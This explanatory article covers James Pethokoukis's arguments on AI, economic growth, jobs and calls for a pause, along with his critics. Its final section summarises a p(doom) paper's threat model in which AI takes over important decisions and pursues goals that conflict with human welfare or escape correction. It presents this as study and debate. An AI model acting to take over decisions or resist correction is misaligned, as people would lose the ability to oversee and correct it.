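# James Pethokoukis on artificial intelligence: economic growth, existential risk and calls for a pause

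## Who Pethokoukis is and what "The Conservative Futurist" argues

James Pethokoukis is an American economic policy analyst who argues that faster technological progress, particularly in artificial intelligence, could end half a century of slow growth in the United States. Since 2011 he has worked at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank in Washington, where he is a senior fellow. The Foresight Institute's page *James Pethokoukis* also lists AEI's blog and its Political Economy podcast among his duties. He was previously a financial journalist at *Investor's Business Daily*, *US News & World Report* and Reuters. Much of his writing on AI appears in his Substack newsletter, *Faster, Please!*, which has a podcast of the same name. He set out his general position in *The Conservative Futurist: How to Create the Sci-Fi World We Were Promised* (2023), which he still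 quotes when he argues about AI.

### From postwar optimism to the Great Downshift

The book's story starts in the 1950s and 1960s, and Pethokoukis cares more about what Americans expected then than about what they built. He described the mood to Brink Lindsey in *How to create the sci-fi world we were promised, with James Pethokoukis* (2024), an interview for the Niskanen Center, another Washington think tank. At one conference of the time, nearly all the executives, officials and think-tank researchers assumed that growth would be fast unless there was a nuclear war. Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970) warned that growth would be so fast that it would drive people mad. Pethokoukis wants to revive those expectations but not the society of the time, which he called a bad world for a lot of people.

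Some of the optimism rested on luck. Pethokoukis himself notes that the United States produced about 60 percent of the world's manufactures in 1950. *Standing Beside History, Yelling 'Go!'*, a review in The Dispatch, points out that this was because the war had greatly strengthened American industry and left its competitors in ruins.

The expectations failed around 1973. Pethokoukis calls what followed the Great Downshift, a slowdown in US productivity growth and technological ambition that he says has lasted ever since, except for a break in the late 1990s. Productivity here means labour productivity, or economic output per hour worked. Small differences in its growth rate compound, so output per hour doubles in about 23 years at 3 percent a year but takes about 47 years at 1.5 percent.

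One cause he names for the slowdown in growth was not anyone's choice. By the 1970s, every factory had electricity and engines were used wherever they were useful, so the big gains from both were over. Growth now needed new general-purpose technologies, which, like electricity or computing, spread through most of the economy and prompt further inventions. These proved harder to find than anyone had assumed.

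The other causes were decisions. On *The Ezra Klein Show*, in the episode *A Conservative Futurist and a Supply-Side Liberal Walk Into a Podcast …*, Pethokoukis called two of them "screamingly obvious": the country stopped spending on research as it had in the 1960s, and it began to regulate as though regulation cost nothing. Robert Bellafiore qualifies the first claim in his review for The New Atlantis, *Accelerating to Where?* (2024). National spending on research and development is still about 3 percent of GDP, much as it was during the space race, but the government's share has fallen. On regulation, Pethokoukis lists things that became hard to build, including reactors, supersonic aircraft, high-speed rail and housing in productive cities. He admits that his own side did little about it. He told Lindsey that such rules were never a major issue on the right, and that presidential candidates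 did not call for changes to the National Environmental Policy Act, the law behind environmental reviews of federal projects.

Culture is a large part of Pethokoukis's answer to what he thinks is the deep puzzle, why the slowdown lasted so long. In his account, Vietnam and Watergate destroyed trust in large institutions, the environmental movement taught people to look for the downsides of every new technology, and Hollywood made films about killer robots. This part of his answer is the hardest to test, because the exhaustion of earlier inventions, tighter rules and gloomier films all arrived within a few years of one another, and slow growth could as easily have caused the gloom as resulted from it. The Dispatch's reviewer had a similar doubt about his proposed remedy, finding it unclear whether exciting images of the future change attitudes to technology, follow them, or have little to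 do with them.

Pethokoukis proposes changes to both policy and culture. He wants more public money for research, repairs to infrastructure that would probably cost over $1 trillion, looser zoning, quicker environmental review and more immigration. He also wants optimistic science fiction, a revival of world's fairs, and a "Genesis Clock" in response to the Doomsday Clock of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Its hands would move towards dawn as deep poverty shrank and people found cures for diseases and learned to deflect asteroids. When Lindsey asked him how worried he was, on a scale of one to ten, that the culture would undo the benefits of the new technologies, he answered eight or nine.

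### Up Wing and Down Wing

Pethokoukis uses "Up Wing" for people who welcome technological change and expect it to solve large problems, and "Down Wing" for those who stress its limits and dangers. He borrowed the terms from the futurist F. M. Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030 and published *Up-Wingers* in 1973. Esfandiary was a transhumanist, someone who hopes that technology will carry humans past their biological limits, but Pethokoukis says that he himself is not one.

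He prefers this division to left and right because he finds those labels a poor guide to where people stand on the questions he thinks decide living standards. Some progressives now want to build housing and clean power as much as he does, while populists on the right oppose the immigration and trade he favours. When Lindsey listed Pethokoukis's departures from conservative orthodoxy, including support for doubling government research, denser cities and perhaps a basic income, Pethokoukis conceded that conservative futurists are not "legion on the right". Asked later about progressives who want to build, he said that one should take friends where one finds them, and that getting housing and energy right would matter more than whether the top tax rate is 42 or 52 percent. He imagines a "Progress and Prosperity Party" in the book, but in the interview he called a new party unlikely and hoped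 for bigger pro-growth factions within the two existing parties.

The Up Wing and Down Wing labels fit the housing debate well. They fit the AI debate less well because they describe a temperament, and someone can want reactors, vaccines and moon bases and still fear AI. Pethokoukis has written in his newsletter that AI, if it proves as powerful as its builders expect, may bring "the final fight between Up Wing and Down Wing thinking". He adds that the interests now warning about AI are the ones that earlier called for social upheaval to stop climate change (he does regard carbon pollution as a real problem). That may be true of some of them, but it has no bearing on whether the warning about AI is correct.

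### Precaution, nuclear power and AI

The precautionary principle is the rule that society should hold back a new technology until someone shows it to be safe. The opposing proactionary principle is that innovation should go ahead while people watch for harms and correct them, because society also loses something by not acting. Pethokoukis favors the proactionary principle, writing in the book that "the burden of proof is on the defender of stasis."

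His main example is nuclear power. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island strengthened a turn against reactors that was already under way, and the United States more or less stopped building them, while France continued. A regulator who reasons by precaution considers what a reactor might do if it failed, but not what the power company will burn instead, which in the United States was largely coal and gas. Pethokoukis told Lindsey that if America had got nuclear power right, it could have more or less eliminated climate change as a problem. That is surely too strong, since cars and steelworks also emit carbon and America is only one country. But the refusal to build reactors did cause harm, and the precautionary rule gave nobody a reason to measure it.

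The lesson applies only partly to AI. Correcting harms as they appear works only if people survive to correct them, and even a severe reactor accident leaves most of the country intact. The people most afraid of AI worry about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. They think it poses an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe, and trial and error can't fix a mistake of that kind. Pethokoukis takes such dangers seriously, and told Lindsey that planetary defence would be among his top five issues if he ran for president. But he argues that standing still is dangerous too, and in *AI acceleration*, published in Faster, Please!, he discussed a paper on why faster progress may be safer.

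The book is bullish on AI. Bellafiore describes its approach to AI, biotechnology, energy, robotics and space as "pedal-to-the-metal". Pethokoukis began writing in 2020, when the working title was *Lost Future*, and turned in the manuscript around January 2023, about two months after the release of ChatGPT. He credits that release with helping to turn the book from a lament into something more hopeful, but he wrote most of it before chatbots were a public issue.

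In *The economics of AI apocalypse* (2025), Pethokoukis wrote that a federally funded "moonshot" on AI safety, meaning a crash programme on the scale of Apollo, "might be warranted", and noted that he had made the point in *The Conservative Futurist*. He stopped short of proposing such a programme and named no budget or agency. For the present, he recommended proceeding carefully and adjusting along the way.

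### What the reviewers objected to

Both reviewers liked most of the policies, but Bellafiore, in The New Atlantis, objects to what Pethokoukis thinks policies can do. Hardly anyone opposes curing disease or building homes, Bellafiore argues, so these aims cannot make a programme conservative, or even political. Politics begins where people want things they cannot all have. In Bellafiore's reading, Pethokoukis treats such conflicts as leftovers from an age of scarcity and replaces them with calculations about means. Bellafiore calls this hope *doux technologie*, after *doux commerce*, the Enlightenment belief that trade softens old hatreds.

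He answers that new technology creates new conflicts over goals, such as whether people should extend their lives indefinitely or grow children in artificial wombs, and what the law should do about surveillance and AI-generated pornography. Faster growth doesn't resolve these conflicts, and he calls speed without a chosen destination "mere drift".

A more modest version of Pethokoukis's view, that growth can make disputes easier to live with even if it never ends them, survives the criticism. He told Lindsey that inequality rose in the 1990s but people did not obsess over it, because the economy was booming and their own lives were improving. Growth can ease disputes over shares of income in this way, but it does little for a dispute over artificial wombs, and some of the dispute over AI is of that kind.

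The Dispatch's reviewer, a former junior colleague of Pethokoukis at AEI, complained that Pethokoukis never grounds the book's conservatism. Pethokoukis defines it as classical liberalism, and economic freedom above all, and says little about traditional institutions, virtues outside the market or what a human being is. He quotes with approval the futurist Ray Kurzweil on changing "the nature of mortality in a post-biological future". The reviewer remarks that one need not hate the car to find that dream less than conservative.

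The same reviewer thought Pethokoukis wrote too little about people whom progress leaves worse off. He discusses the "Engels' pause", when English workers' pay stagnated during the Industrial Revolution while output grew, and the families who suffered from it, but he has few answers for people in their position today. This is probably the more damaging gap, because he wants to win over a public frightened of losing its jobs to AI.

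In the interview with Lindsey, Pethokoukis said he wants to conserve the liberal inheritance of individual rights, personal freedom and markets, build on it and pass it on, and he cited Edmund Burke on the tie between past, present and future. That is a coherent aim for a conservative in a country with a liberal founding. It covers law and the economy but leaves open whether anything about human beings themselves needs protecting from technology, and his next critic attacked him on that point.

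### The dispute with Gregory Conti

Gregory Conti, who teaches politics at Princeton, argues in *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here*, published in Compact in July 2026, that conservatives should work to end the pursuit of superintelligence. He also wants them to limit the spread of "anthropomorphic AI" where it competes with human writers and artists. He uses the term for models that mimic human personality, emotion and thought. He considers regulation inadequate because conservatives, who think regulators are clumsy and biased, cannot consistently let AI advance now and trust officials to control it later.

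Conti does not fit the Down Wing label neatly. He rejects degrowth, the idea that rich economies should stop expanding, and thinks that claims about how many resources AI uses are overblown. His objection is that AI is unlike earlier inventions. The steam engine made particular tasks cheaper, while AI companies aim to surpass people in all creative and cognitive work, and their products can already use language, which only people could do before. He is therefore not reassured by the fact that people adapted to railways. He also does not accept that higher output is enough to justify AI, since countries rightly refuse to bring back child labour even though it could raise GDP.

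Conti then directs the argument at admirers of the market. Under capitalism, most people live on wages set by a market. If machines do the work, people will live on government transfers or on jobs that the state invents for them, which Conti calls the death of capitalism. He finds support in Marx, who expected production to become too efficient for an economy based on exchange, and in David Hume, who thought that property rights would serve no purpose if abundance were unlimited. Conti argues that democracy would end too, because a state that lived on revenue from AI would have less need of its citizens, as rulers who live on oil do.

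Much of the essay concerns harm that Conti believes AI is already doing. He says cheating has made assigning papers pointless, so students lose the practice of working out a thought on the page and having a specialist judge it. Readers can no longer be sure that a person wrote a letter. People also cannot really opt out, he argues, because once enough people adopt a technology, everyone else must follow. His example is the smartphone, which Congress never required but hardly anyone of working age can now do without.

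Some parts of this case are stronger than others. The argument about capitalism fails if AI companies' forecasts are wrong. The argument about present harm does not depend on those forecasts, but Conti supports it mostly with his own classroom experience and his reading in philosophy, and with little measurement. He also writes that nobody can know what will happen, but soon afterwards that "we can be confident" of a less free society.

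Pethokoukis replied in August 2026, in *Yes, conservatives can support advanced AI*, that he "couldn't disagree more". He introduced Compact to his readers through a hostile description of it as an "illiberal front", which describes the magazine but doesn't address Conti's argument. His summary of the reply, in Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #45*, has more substance. He argues that people still prize art made by humans, and that human effort and presence have kept their value through 250 years of technological progress. He adds that economists, given scenarios of rapid AI progress, still foresee plenty of work for people for decades. He considers cheating a solvable problem and AI tutoring a badly underrated opportunity. He also thinks Conti, like many technologists, underestimates the real-world constraints on a "singularity", a runaway acceleration driven by AI.

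The economists' scenarios are the strongest of these points because they bear directly on whether wages disappear. The 250-year record is weaker because Conti argues that AI breaks with that record, so citing it cannot refute him. Tutoring could teach students a great deal, but it would not by itself restore their habit of writing without help. Pethokoukis's summary does not answer the complaint that nobody can really opt out, and this omission should trouble a writer whose conservatism rests on personal freedom.

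His last example is Ronald Reagan. The summary reprints a book passage about Reagan's faith that technology could end the nuclear threat through the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile shield, and about his fondness for Thomas Paine's line on beginning the world over again. Reagan's example shows that a conservative *can* embrace technology, which is all the reply's title asserts, but Conti's claim is about what conservatives *should* do. Bellafiore had already objected to the Paine line in 2024, arguing that people who scorn what they inherited can hardly expect their heirs to finish what they start. The passage also opens by suggesting that Reagan was perhaps "a genetic error in the DNA code of American conservatism", which comes close to conceding that the conservative tradition supports Conti's view.

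## How AI could raise economic growth, and how fast

Over the long run, an economy's growth rate is roughly the growth rate of its workforce plus that of its labour productivity. In *Trump's 3% growth challenge*, a newsletter essay from November 2024, Pethokoukis quoted JPMorgan's estimates for the United States: 0.45 percent a year from the workforce and 1.35 percent from productivity, or 1.8 percent together. The Federal Reserve and the Congressional Budget Office expected about the same total. Americans are ageing and the government has restricted immigration, so the workforce probably won't grow much faster. Faster economic growth would therefore have to come mostly from productivity, which Pethokoukis expects AI to raise in two ways.

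### Cheaper work and faster research

The first way is ordinary automation. Economists at Goldman Sachs, whose forecasts Pethokoukis often relies on, think AI could eventually do about a quarter of the work tasks in rich countries. They estimate that this would raise annual productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points for ten years, once most businesses have adopted AI. Some of that would only replace gains that older technology was already bringing, so the net addition to economic growth is about 0.4 points, as Pethokoukis noted in *We can do it! How our decisions can accelerate economic growth*.

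Automation of this kind raises growth only temporarily. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Rinehart (2026), an AEI colleague of Pethokoukis, compared some inventions to light bulbs. They raise output per hour while they spread, but growth returns to its old rate once everybody has them. The second way AI could raise growth is by improving research itself, which could keep growth higher for longer. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023), in *Machines of mind*, expect language models both to make workers more productive and to speed up innovation. Faster innovation would help because new ideas now take more research to produce. The Week's *Is the great stagnation over?* quotes an estimate that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

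In *Does AI have to cure cancer?* (February 2026), Pethokoukis cited a Goldman analysis in which about 10 percent of AI-developed drug candidates succeed, compared with about 6 percent historically. At those rates, the same number of candidates would produce about two-thirds more drugs, though each candidate would still have to go through trials in people.

This growth would not require superintelligence. In September 2025 Pethokoukis published *AI as a "normal technology" would still be amazing*, whose title refers to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's view that AI will spread gradually, as earlier technologies did. He compared Goldman's estimate that the US economy can grow by 2.1 to 2.3 percent a year with the official estimate of 1.8 percent. An economy doubles in about 39 years at 1.8 percent and in about 30 years at 2.3 percent.

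Nine years is an optimistic estimate of the time saved. Goldman Sachs' *What Is the US Economy's Potential Growth Rate?* (2025) forecasts growth of 2.1 percent a year for 2025 to 2029 and faster growth only in the early 2030s. At 2.1 percent, the economy would take 33 years to double. Saving the full nine years would require 2.3 percent growth for a generation, far longer than the forecast covers. Goldman's economists also think that official statistics mismeasure investment, payrolls and hours, so AI doesn't account for the whole gap.

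### Why he expects a delay

Rinehart told the senators that electric motors did not overtake steam in American factories until about 1920, although factories had begun installing them in the 1890s. Pethokoukis expects a similar lag for AI. He explained why in *AI anxiety* (February 2026), a reply to a viral essay by Matt Shumer that compared the state of AI to the first weeks of Covid.

One reason is the productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity lags or dips while firms reorganise around a new technology, then rises. Suppose a firm of 100 people sets ten of them to redesigning its procedures for a year. Statisticians count their hours as work but don't count the better procedures as output, so measured productivity falls by a tenth. When the new procedures raise output, the accounts include the gain but not the investment that produced it, so the figures overstate the improvement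 in productivity.

Pethokoukis's favourite precedent is Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve. In September 1996 Greenspan argued against raising interest rates because he believed computers were lifting productivity, although the official data did not yet clearly show it. *FP! Week In Review #38* retells the story and says he was right. But the J-curve argument is risky because it predicts weak figures in the early years, so those figures can't count against it. It needs a date by which the gains should appear, and Goldman provided one in *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*.

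The Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol, slows growth more gradually. As a sector becomes more efficient, its prices fall, and people spend a growing share of their income on things that have not become cheaper, such as nursing or live music. If productivity rises by 10 percent a year in a fifth of the economy and by 1 percent in the rest, overall productivity grows by 2.8 percent. If falling prices then shrink the fast sector to a tenth of spending, overall growth drops to 1.9 percent, although neither sector has slowed down.

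Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, identifies the most important limit on how fast AI could raise growth, which is that a process can go only as fast as its slowest step. If AI does a share *s* of all work at no cost and people move to the remaining tasks, output per hour rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). For the quarter of working hours in Goldman's estimate, that is a one-time gain of one third, even if the machines are infinitely fast. Goldman itself assumes a gain of 15 percent, spread over about a decade.

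### One firm that reorganised

Pethokoukis cites C.H. Robinson, a freight broker in Minnesota, as a company that already benefits from AI. In *AI agents are a real thing and doing real work* (January 2026), he drew on a JPMorgan case study of the company's more than 30 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves. Staff used to answer about 60 percent of requests for price quotes and took up to 20 minutes on each, according to Fortune (2026). An agent now answers every request in about 30 seconds. Agents also create about 5,500 orders a day, which saves 600 hours of work, or roughly six and a half minutes an order.

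Dave Bozeman, the chief executive, said in McKinsey's *The Exchange* that productivity had risen by more than 40 percent since the end of 2022. By July, Fortune (2026) was reporting a rise of 45 percent. Over about the same period, a slump in shipping cut the company's revenue by about 34 percent, but earnings per share grew at double-digit rates. These are the company's own measurements, but higher earnings per share on a third less revenue show that something about the business has clearly changed.

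It is harder to tell how much of the change is due to AI. C.H. Robinson's *Benefits of AI Go Way Beyond Productivity* attributes the results to using AI within a disciplined operating model adapted from Toyota's "lean" methods. The company also employs 450 software engineers and data scientists. This fits the J-curve well, since the firm had already reorganised before the payoff came, but it means that nobody can credit the 40 percent to AI alone. For the country as a whole, such savings become growth only if the people and money they free produce something elsewhere.

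A firm that uses AI to cut its costs may not keep the savings. On 12 February 2026, a press release from a former karaoke company that had moved into AI made investors fear that software would replace freight brokers. Overdrive's *Will AI kill brokerages?* (2026) reports that C.H. Robinson's shares fell by as much as 24 percent that day. If every broker can buy similar AI agents, competition will force them to pass most of the savings on to shippers. That would hurt brokers' profits, but the savings would still contribute to economic growth.

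### The two Consensuses

Pethokoukis names two camps in the argument about speed. The Acela Corridor Consensus, named after the express train between Washington and Boston, is the view among East Coast economists that AI is important but will change the economy gradually. The San Francisco Consensus is the view that superintelligence is near and will break with all economic precedent, for good or ill. In *How fast is transformative AI approaching?* (2026), he places himself in the first camp "both geographically and intellectually" and says he therefore constantly tries to find evidence that that camp is too cautious. He thought the evidence he had collected by July was suggestive, though perhaps not decisive.

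The camps overlap more than their names suggest. Daniel Rock, a Wharton economist who stresses how slowly firms reorganise, told Pethokoukis in *The future of work in an age of AI* (2026) that productivity might grow by 2 to 4 percent a year in an optimistic case. Growth of 4 percent would be extraordinary by the standards of the Great Downshift.

Pethokoukis wrote in *FP! Week In Review #41* that superintelligence could come "sooner rather than later", but he dismissed the growth figures in the scenario AI 2040 as economically absurd. Sebastian Mallaby, the biographer of Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, thinks the best models are improving very fast but companies will take a long time to reorganize around them. His view, given in an interview with Pethokoukis in the same issue, would make the two positions compatible.

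Pethokoukis takes most of his growth figures from Goldman, and he notes that Goldman's work on jobs concerns AI that automates particular tasks, not AI that can replace people at everything. If superintelligence arrives soon, the growth forecasts no longer apply, and he would need another reason to expect gradual change.

### What he expects for jobs

On employment Pethokoukis accepts that AI will destroy some jobs and denies that it will cause lasting mass unemployment. He made the first point bluntly in *Brace yourself* (2025), where he wrote that a general-purpose technology that left every firm's demand for labour unchanged "wouldn't be much of a GPT". The second rests on Goldman figures that he went through in *Don't Expect an AI Job Apocalypse* (2026). Goldman expects AI to displace 6 to 7 percent of jobs over the whole period of adoption. The effect on unemployment depends on how fast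 that happens and on how many workers AI replaces:

| Goldman's scenario | Peak rise in the unemployment rate |
|---|---|
| Adoption over about a decade | A little over 0.5 points, about 1 million people |
| Faster adoption, or more displacement than with past technologies | About 1.2 points |
| Both together | About 2.4 points, about 4 million people |

Even in the worst case, Goldman treats the rise as temporary, lasting while people retrain and find other work. This view has historical support, since only about 40 percent of today's workers have jobs that existed 85 years ago. Pethokoukis wants to adjust the safety net for those who lose out, but says he will "take the trade-off" of disruption for faster growth in living standards and better medicine.

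Pethokoukis often cites radiology as a job that AI has changed but not eliminated. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, predicted in 2016 that machines would make radiologists obsolete within five years. Pethokoukis reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had since increased its radiology staff by 55 percent, while more than 250 algorithms took over routine measurements. Radiology may be unusual, though, because hospitals had more scans than people to read them. Customer support workers may fare worse, and Pethokoukis himself has noted that Salesforce cut 4,000 support jobs after deploying AI agents.

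In *Thinking machines won't need us. And that's OK* (November 2025), he also discussed a model by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo of an economy in which machines can do everything. Workers' absolute incomes could keep rising in the model even while their share of total income shrank, because the computing needed to replicate their skills would set their wages. That is some comfort about incomes, but the economy in the model no longer needs people, which was Conti's worry.

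### The case that the gains will be small

The sceptics' best evidence comes from Jones himself. In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), he observes that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive. US growth did not rise above its historical average of about 2 percent. All the inventions since the 19th century may have been necessary just to keep growth at that rate. On this reading, AI is the next invention that keeps growth from falling, and a forecaster who adds its benefits to the old trend counts them twice.

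Direct estimates of AI's effect also vary widely. *Forecasts of AI Growth Extended* (2025) compares Goldman's estimate of 1.5 percentage points a year with 0.4 to 1.3 from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and 0.15 from the Penn Wharton Budget Model at the University of Pennsylvania. The Penn Wharton estimate is a tenth of Goldman's even though it treats 40 percent of labour income as exposed to automation. High exposure can still produce a low estimate because economists count only the share of work that firms will actually hand to AI, then multiply it by the cost saved on that work. If the share is 5 percent and the saving is 15 percent, output rises by 0.75 percent in total, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year over ten years.

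Mallaby thinks MIT's Daron Acemoglu, one of the more cautious economists in this debate, is too pessimistic, partly because he suspects Acemoglu doesn't use AI tools. That is a poor reason, because people who use a model learn what it can do but little about how many firms will reorganise around it. A better objection is that the sceptics' estimate depends on which tasks AI can perform cheaply, and that list keeps growing. Jones's comparison with computers has the same weakness, because computers made calculation almost free but left people to do nearly everything else.

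### The case for explosive growth

In *Could AI accelerate economic growth?*, Tom Davidson, an economist at the research group Forethought, accepts the economist Bryan Caplan's view that new technologies typically bring a one-time gain. He agrees that AI of the GPT-4 generation should be seen this way. The argument for explosive growth concerns later systems that can do research themselves.

Growth depends on new ideas, and until now ideas have depended on the number of people looking for them, which nobody can increase quickly. In a November 2025 podcast interview, Davidson explained to Pethokoukis how AI could remove that limit. Once AI can do the work of AI researchers, a company can run many copies of it on the chips it already owns. The copies find better algorithms, the same chips then run more or smarter copies, and the cycle repeats without new factories. Davidson calls this a software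 intelligence explosion, and thinks there is an even chance that AI will fully automate an AI lab within a decade. The cycle accelerates only if each doubling of research effort more than doubles software efficiency. Otherwise, progress slows down again even if AI does all the research.

The wider economy would grow faster later, once AI ran robots and factories that could build more robots and factories. Davidson thinks growth could then exceed 30 percent a year, enough to double an economy in under three years.

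Jones's bottleneck limits how far output per hour can eventually rise, but growth can still be explosive on the way there. By the formula above, automating a quarter of all work raises output per hour by a third. Automating 95 percent raises it twentyfold, and if that took 30 years, productivity would grow by an average of more than 10 percent a year. Much therefore depends on whether AI stops at a quarter of the work or goes on to nearly all of it, and the economic history of electricity can't settle that. Davidson names constraints too, including public resistance and the difficulty of keeping such systems under control. These are mostly political and safety problems, and an economist's growth model isn't much help in assessing them either.

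### Capability and output in 2026

The year's evidence about capability favours the San Francisco camp. In May 2026 Pethokoukis described coding benchmarks on which scores had risen from 2 percent to nearly perfect in a year. METR, a research group, measures the length of tasks AI can complete by itself, based on how long they take skilled humans. That length had grown from seconds to more than 12 hours. The speed has surprised people in both camps. Mallaby, who began his book in 2022, told Pethokoukis that he had not expected AI to break out as fast as it did. *Could AI accelerate economic growth?* quotes a post from the days of GPT-4 in which Caplan wrote that the technology had moved ten times faster in a year than he expected, though he also predicted "modest & gradual" economic effects.

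Evidence about output is much thinner. Goldman puts productivity growth at 2 percent a year over the five years to late 2025, compared with about 1.5 percent before the pandemic. But those five years began well before ChatGPT's release, and in *The Age of AI* Pethokoukis listed three other possible explanations: remote work, better matching of workers to jobs after the mass resignations of the pandemic, and a wave of new firms. Each would raise productivity only once. In July 2026 he included a *New York Times* article headlined "U.S. Workers Are More Productive Than Ever. A.I. Isn't the Key." in his good news for the week. The journalist Derek Thompson observed in 2026 that growth was still average three and a half years after ChatGPT's release.

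Studies of particular workplaces suggest where some of AI's gains are lost. In a survey by the software company Workday, described in Axios' *AI+* (2026), 85 percent of respondents said AI saved them between one and seven hours a week, but they lost about 37 percent of that time correcting and checking its work. Gains are also lost in programming, where AI is strongest. In June 2026 Pethokoukis discussed a paper by economists who found that most of the gain in writing code disappeared before it reached finished products. He had already argued in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (2026) that a new METR record would not by itself persuade companies to hand work over to AI.

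Investors are betting that the gains will come. In a Faster, Please! piece about Greenspan, Pethokoukis noted that market prices were pulling further ahead of baseline estimates of AI's economic value, and that only optimistic assumptions, including rapid adoption and large productivity gains, could close the gap. Share prices reflect what investors expect, not what AI has produced. So far, the productivity figures are consistent with both Goldman's forecast and Penn Wharton's. Goldman expects a measurable effect in 2027, so the national data have not yet confirmed or disproved its forecast.

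The labour market has so far fit Pethokoukis's view better than predictions of a collapse. Econbrowser's *Announced Job Layoffs Attributed to AI* (2026) reports that employers blamed AI for 4.5 percent of announced layoffs in 2025 and 7 percent in January 2026. Cuts by DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, accounted for about 24 percent of the 2025 total. Unemployment was still under 5 percent when Thompson wrote.

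If AI leads firms to hire fewer graduates, layoff data won't show it. Pethokoukis has cited payroll data in which employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI fell by 13 percent. He has also cited a study showing that these occupations began to weaken before ChatGPT. In *The AI jobs 'bloodbath' that keeps getting postponed* (2026), he argued that immigration restrictions, tariffs, budget cuts and business uncertainty had reduced monthly job growth from about 175,000 to near zero. These explanations could all be partly true, and the aggregate figures can't separate them.

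Davidson's case depends on narrower evidence about AI's contribution to research. Pethokoukis reported that Anthropic's internal measure of how much its models speed up training had risen 52-fold, and Mallaby said that the company's base case was that a model would write its own successor by the end of 2028. Both concern software, where a computer can test an idea in minutes. Progress has been slower outside software. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, made its breakthrough in 2020, but Pethokoukis noted in May 2026 that drug development was still very slow.

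## His objections to arguments that AI may end humanity

Pethokoukis's fullest answer to people who fear extinction is *The economics of AI apocalypse*, his March 2025 essay about *The Economics of p(doom)*, a paper by two economists in Warsaw and Vienna (Growiec and Prettner, 2025). They find that a benevolent planner would accept almost no risk of extinction in return for the wealth AI could bring. Pethokoukis concluded that anyone who accepts this reasoning should want to end the development of AI that carries such a risk.

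### The case for refusing the gamble

The "p(doom)" in the title is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Growiec and Prettner list estimates from below 0.01 percent, by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to above 95 percent, by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Geoffrey Hinton says about 50 percent, and the heads of several AI companies have mentioned 10 to 25 percent. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 from any cause fell from 9 percent in February 2025 to 5 percent in March 2026, and AI accounted for most of the estimated risk both times. Forecasters there may lean towards optimism, because no one would be left to score their forecasts if humanity died out.

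The paper breaks p(doom) into four steps. AI must become better than people at every economically valuable task, and it must take over the important decisions. Then either its goals conflict with human welfare from the start, or they fit at first but nobody can correct them when circumstances change. If every step has an even chance, the probability of immediate conflict is 12.5 percent and that of delayed conflict is 6.25 percent, for a total of about 19 percent. The takeover needn't be violent, because firms may hand decisions to AI to keep up with faster competitors. Disaster could then come from a goal that omits something vital, such as maximising consumption under a definition that leaves out fresh water, or from the breakdown of machines that people no longer know how to run.

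Nobody can verify such probabilities, so Growiec and Prettner calculate how much risk the planner would accept. In their baseline, AI raises economic growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year but may kill everyone when it takes over. The choice depends mostly on risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At 1.5, a realistic figure according to the empirical literature, wellbeing has an upper limit however rich people become. The planner therefore builds the AI only if the risk of extinction is below 0.28 percent. If extinction is certain but delayed, the planner builds it only if extinction is at least 196 years away.

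### What safety is worth

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Charles Jones, the economist behind the bottleneck argument about growth, asks how much to spend on reducing the risk if AI is coming anyway. He starts from the value US government agencies place on a life, about $10 million. At that value, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6 percent of GDP per person.

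How much to spend on safety depends on whether the spending would work, as well as on what people would pay. Jones's baseline assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk, and that a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Even under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Across ten million simulations with varied assumptions, the best spending level averages 8.1 percent of GDP. These calculations give no weight to future generations. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid pandemic to limit a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

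In a third of the simulations, the best amount to spend is zero, because the risk is tiny or the spending barely reduces it. This is the argument's weak point, because nobody has data on how much a dollar of safety research reduces the risk. One percent of US GDP is nearly $300 billion a year. Growiec and Prettner cite estimates that the world spent about $50 million on catastrophic AI risk in 2020, and that in 2022 about 400 people worked on alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals fit human welfare. The field has grown since, but it could hardly use hundreds of billions of dollars soon.

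### How much depends on the assumptions

Pethokoukis objects that Growiec and Prettner's conclusions rest on "assumptions about risk and future value that can't be proven", and that slightly different assumptions would lead to different recommendations. He is right. In the paper's own tables, the tolerable risk rises from 0.28 percent to about 45 percent if risk aversion falls from 1.5 to 1.

A less visible assumption matters about as much. The limits in the paper imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life would be no better than death. At that ratio, someone who now consumes $47,000 a year would find life just worth living on one dollar a year. People would already have 99.5 percent of the wellbeing that consumption could ever give them, so the planner won't risk much for more growth. The limits also imply that a year of life is worth more than 400 times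 a year's consumption. Jones's $10 million, spread over the 40 or so years that an average American has left, makes it worth four or five times a year's consumption. Using that value in the baseline and changing nothing else raises the tolerable risk to roughly 20 percent.

A limit of 20 percent falls within the range that heads of AI companies have given for p(doom). The decision to build would then depend on whose estimate is right, and the model can't be used to determine that. So this objection seriously weakens the conclusion that a sensible planner would almost never build the AI.

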